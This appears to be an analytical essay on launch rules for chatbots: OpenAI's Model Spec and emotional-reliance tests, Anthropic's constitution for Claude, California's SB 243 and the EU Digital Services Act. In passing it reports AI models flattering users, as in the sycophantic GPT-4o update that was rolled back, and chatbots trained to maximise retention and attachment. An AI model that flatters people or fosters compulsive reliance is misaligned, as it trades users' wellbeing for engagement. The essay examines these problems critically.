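The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), added in September, forbids a model to pursue goals beyond its instructions. The October 27 version lists revenue and selling upgrades among the forbidden goals but does not name engagement. In one example, a user who is short of money asks whether to pay for ChatGPT, and the approved answer is that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the section also commits the company to optimise answers for users' benefit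 and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying this rule requires someone to decide which time is beneficial, and OpenAI named no measure for it.

OpenAI's rule "Respect real-world ties", added in October, bars the model from any relationship that undermines a person's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". If a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may answer warmly, but it may not claim a special bond or suggest that other people could never understand the user as well. Developers who build companion apps on OpenAI's models cannot switch this rule off. OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy as a default, which users or developers can override. This allows for requests such as a flattering wedding toast, but it also means that users have weaker protection from sycophancy, the fault that forced the April 2025 rollback, than from emotional reliance.

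The larger limitation is that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", as OpenAI put it. Break reminders and notifications fall outside it, as does much of the launch decision. A model can follow every instruction in the Spec and still be released because people came back to it more often in a test, which is partly why OpenAI picked the sycophantic HH. OpenAI reads "No other objectives" as a promise about its own training, which narrows this gap, though outsiders cannot inspect what the company trains for.

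The Spec also does not serve as a standard that each model must meet. OpenAI writes it to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, and admits that its released models do not fully comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests for measuring compliance, and OpenAI published results by section for successive models. OpenAI believes the results show real improvement, although judging older models by newer rules makes the improvement look slightly larger. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI still went ahead with the GPT-4o update "despite recognized issues", in the words of Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

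Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI says it treats the conflict as a serious bug and resolves it by correcting either the model's behaviour or the Spec itself.

OpenAI would have to do so in public, however, because it dates each revision. Critics would notice if "Respect real-world ties" disappeared, but nobody outside a company can see a guardrail limit change on an internal dashboard. The revisions since September 2025 have mostly added protections. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18, and it says the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. In August 2026 it clarified how models should relate to teenagers.

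### The emotional-reliance test

OpenAI came closest to a launch criterion for unhealthy attachment on October 27, 2025, when it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It had long tested for suicide and self-harm. It defines emotional reliance as a pattern of use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

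OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an automated test in which a second model checks whether each reply breaks the company's policy. GPT-5's share of acceptable replies on this test rose from about half in August to 97.6% in October.

OpenAI calculated the August score afterwards, because the test did not exist when that model launched. In August 2025, the company had written that GPT-5 showed "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. That may have been true despite that score, since the test concentrates on cases that earlier models handled badly. But because the model did not have to pass a fixed test, OpenAI could describe it as progress and release it even though it gave unacceptable replies in half of those cases.

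A test like this also avoids much of the problem of statistical power. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. By the standard formula, an A/B test would need about 1.1 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in that share. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance uses more than 1,000 conversations. With 1,000 replies from each model, it would have about the same chance of detecting a fall in the score from 97.6% to 95%, without exposing any users to the worse model.

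However, the test covers only how a model replies to people who already seem attached, not whether the product makes people attached. A more human voice or a better memory could increase attachment without changing any of the graded replies.

The addendum gives scores but no pass mark, and it doesn't say who could waive one. The October model did slightly worse than its predecessor on two other measures: its score for extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and its rate of invented answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Releasing it was still sensible, because it improved greatly on other measures and the small losses may have been noise. But OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to match its predecessor on every measure. Outsiders can't tell whether a fall in the emotional-reliance score to 90% would stop a release, even though the company has promised to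 block launches based on qualitative signals alone.

OpenAI plans to run the test on every new model, so the test could also catch the gradual loss of a protection. This works only if the test stays the same, and OpenAI warns that the test may change and that future results may not be comparable with past ones. OpenAI has already addressed this problem once by running its new test on the old model, so that readers could compare the old and new models on the same test.

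OpenAI has at least once withdrawn a model after release because of a harm measure. In June 2025 it released a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that was meant to improve the length of replies. OpenAI said it rolled that version back within a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

The same release notes say that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", citing feedback from users. Many caveats only make answers longer, but some are useful warnings, and the note doesn't mention any check that the update kept them.

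When OpenAI tested its "safety summaries", it reversed the usual order of metrics, in effect using harm as the success metric and users' preference as the guardrail. It first looked for safer replies, which it says rose by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. It then checked that everyday conversations had not got worse. A feature judged this way can be worth launching even if it does not make ChatGPT more popular.

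### Claude's constitution and its power to end a conversation

In January 2026, Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic warns that products built to capture attention can fail people's long-term interests. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to.

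The constitution also accepts some reliance, if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Someone who turns to Claude for emotional support should get it, but Claude should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

Anthropic's account of healthy engagement is better than OpenAI's because it considers why people come back, while OpenAI treats their return as a sign of usefulness. But it is no easier to apply in a launch review, because a usage log doesn't show whether a person returned out of friendship or compulsion, and the constitution sets no limit on a metric. Anthropic can revise the constitution on its own, and it exempts some specialised models. Businesses that build on Claude can change much of its behaviour, but they may not direct it to manipulate users against the users' own interests.

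In August 2025, Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps when a user is persistently abusive or keeps demanding seriously harmful material. Claude may do this only as a last resort, after attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when a user asks it to. Anthropic did this mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The company is deeply uncertain whether Claude has any, but in tests before release, Opus 4 had shown a pattern of apparent distress when users pressed it for harmful content.

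This feature is meant to benefit the model, so metrics of users' behaviour can't show its benefit, and an ordinary A/B test could only produce evidence against it. Anthropic limited the disruption to users by making the feature rare and easy to get around. Users can start a new conversation immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic also called the feature an ongoing experiment, so it has not promised to keep it.

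Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, ChatGPT should similarly "never change or quit the conversation" when a user discusses mental health. Both companies evidently think that cutting off a person in crisis could do more harm than letting them continue, so reducing use does not always make people safer.

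### California's law on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "companion chatbots", AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a person's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI, Replika and Chai clearly fit. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude probably do too, because they can remember users and talk about personal matters, though a company might dispute this. The law exempts many video game characters, simple voice assistants, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

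As enacted, the law requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

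The legislature set a specific number for the break reminder, which OpenAI did not do. Companies cannot waive that number or remove the reminder, even if a test shows that the reminder lowers use. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The required interval between reminders is lenient. Before Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, its average user spent 70 to 80 minutes a day on the app, so many teenagers would never have seen the reminder. By comparison, Meta must prompt teenagers on Instagram every 15 minutes. The law also lets operators design a reminder that teenagers can dismiss with a tap, and it covers only users the operator knows are minors, so minors who pass as adults get no reminder.

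An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to undergo outside audits and to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed both requirements. The final law regulates some protective features but not the metrics companies use to choose their models, so a company could train a chatbot for retention, as Chai did, and still comply.

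From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. These counts will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the software has become better at detecting distress, or that it now flags people who are fine.

### The EU's duty to assess risks before launch

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the serious risks that their design creates, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must do this every year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, but the Act does not prescribe a reminder or a time limit.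 The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The duty to assess risks before launch has led one company to withdraw a feature from the EU. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that gave people points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch, opened a case and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it within days. In August 2024 the company made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute that would get around the commitment.

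The Commission has moved more slowly against TikTok's main app. It opened an investigation in February 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in February 2026 that infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations made the app addictive. It also found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm and had overlooked signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which fits the 1.4% fall in use that TikTok measured in its own test. The preliminary finding is not a ruling, and TikTok rejected it as false.

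TikTok could drop its rewards for watching videos without changing its business because they were new and separate from the rest of the app. It has much more reason to defend recommendations and endless scrolling, which are the core of its product.

These duties cover few chatbots. They apply only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Character.AI is too small, since even its worldwide audience is well below that number. ChatGPT is large enough, as OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature for the six months to September 2025. But the law was written for services that distribute other people's content or search the web, so it fits private conversations with a chatbot less well.

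The law covers an AI feature more easily when it is inside a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people had used it to make sexualised images. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them. If it finds a violation, it will have applied the pre-launch duty directly to generative AI.

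The table compares the rules on the points that matter most in a launch review.

| Rule | Who sets and can waive the limit | What becomes public | Does it govern removal? | Has it stopped or reversed a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledges on time spent | OpenAI, without a number | The pledges | No | No known case |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI, by revising the text | Text, revisions and compliance scores | Only for the model's behaviour | No known case |
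| OpenAI's emotional-reliance test | OpenAI, with no published pass mark | Scores | Yes, if OpenAI repeats the same test | No known case |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic, by revising the text | Text | Only for the model's behaviour | No known case |
| SB 243 | The legislature | Crisis protocols and referral counts | Yes, for the features it requires | No known case |
| Digital Services Act | The platform assesses, the Commission and courts decide | Redacted risk and audit reports | Probably, if removal creates a serious risk | TikTok Lite's rewards |

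Companies have little reason to announce that they blocked one of their own releases, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that their launch rules have no effect.

### Can fixed rules preserve features that do not work?

Laws that require specific safety features may require the wrong ones. Nobody has shown that a reminder every three hours helps teenagers, and repeatedly telling a lonely person that their companion is not real might make them feel worse. Hiding toxic posts was meant to protect social media users, but it left some of them more anxious and depressed. If a law had required that filter, platforms would have had to keep it until legislators changed the law.

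Companies can add a better protection to the one the law requires, but they can't replace the required one. Suppose a companion app finds that a message triggered by signs of distress works much better than a timed reminder, and that teenagers who have learned to dismiss the reminder also dismiss the message. SB 243 would still require the app to keep the timed reminder.

A launch rule can protect the result instead of a particular feature by letting a company replace a protection if it has evidence that the new one works at least as well. The Meta judgment does this for its content and contact protections. Such a rule does not keep a useless feature in place. If a reminder prevents no harm, almost any harmless replacement will work as well, and the company only has to show that it does.

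Showing that a change does not increase a harm can be difficult when the harm is rare. In the earlier example of severe distress, a company needed about 2.5 million users in each group to have a good chance of proving that a change did not raise the rate by more than 10%. Character.AI's entire audience of minors, estimated at 2 million or more, would be too small for such a test. If a rule demanded this standard from every company, only the largest could improve their protections, and small ones would have to keep their original versions.

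Regulators could accept other evidence from smaller companies, such as tests on difficult conversations or a pooled study across several apps. A company might then pick the test its new feature was most likely to pass. To prevent that, the company could agree on the test and the margin with a regulator before collecting any data, and keep the old protection until it had the results.
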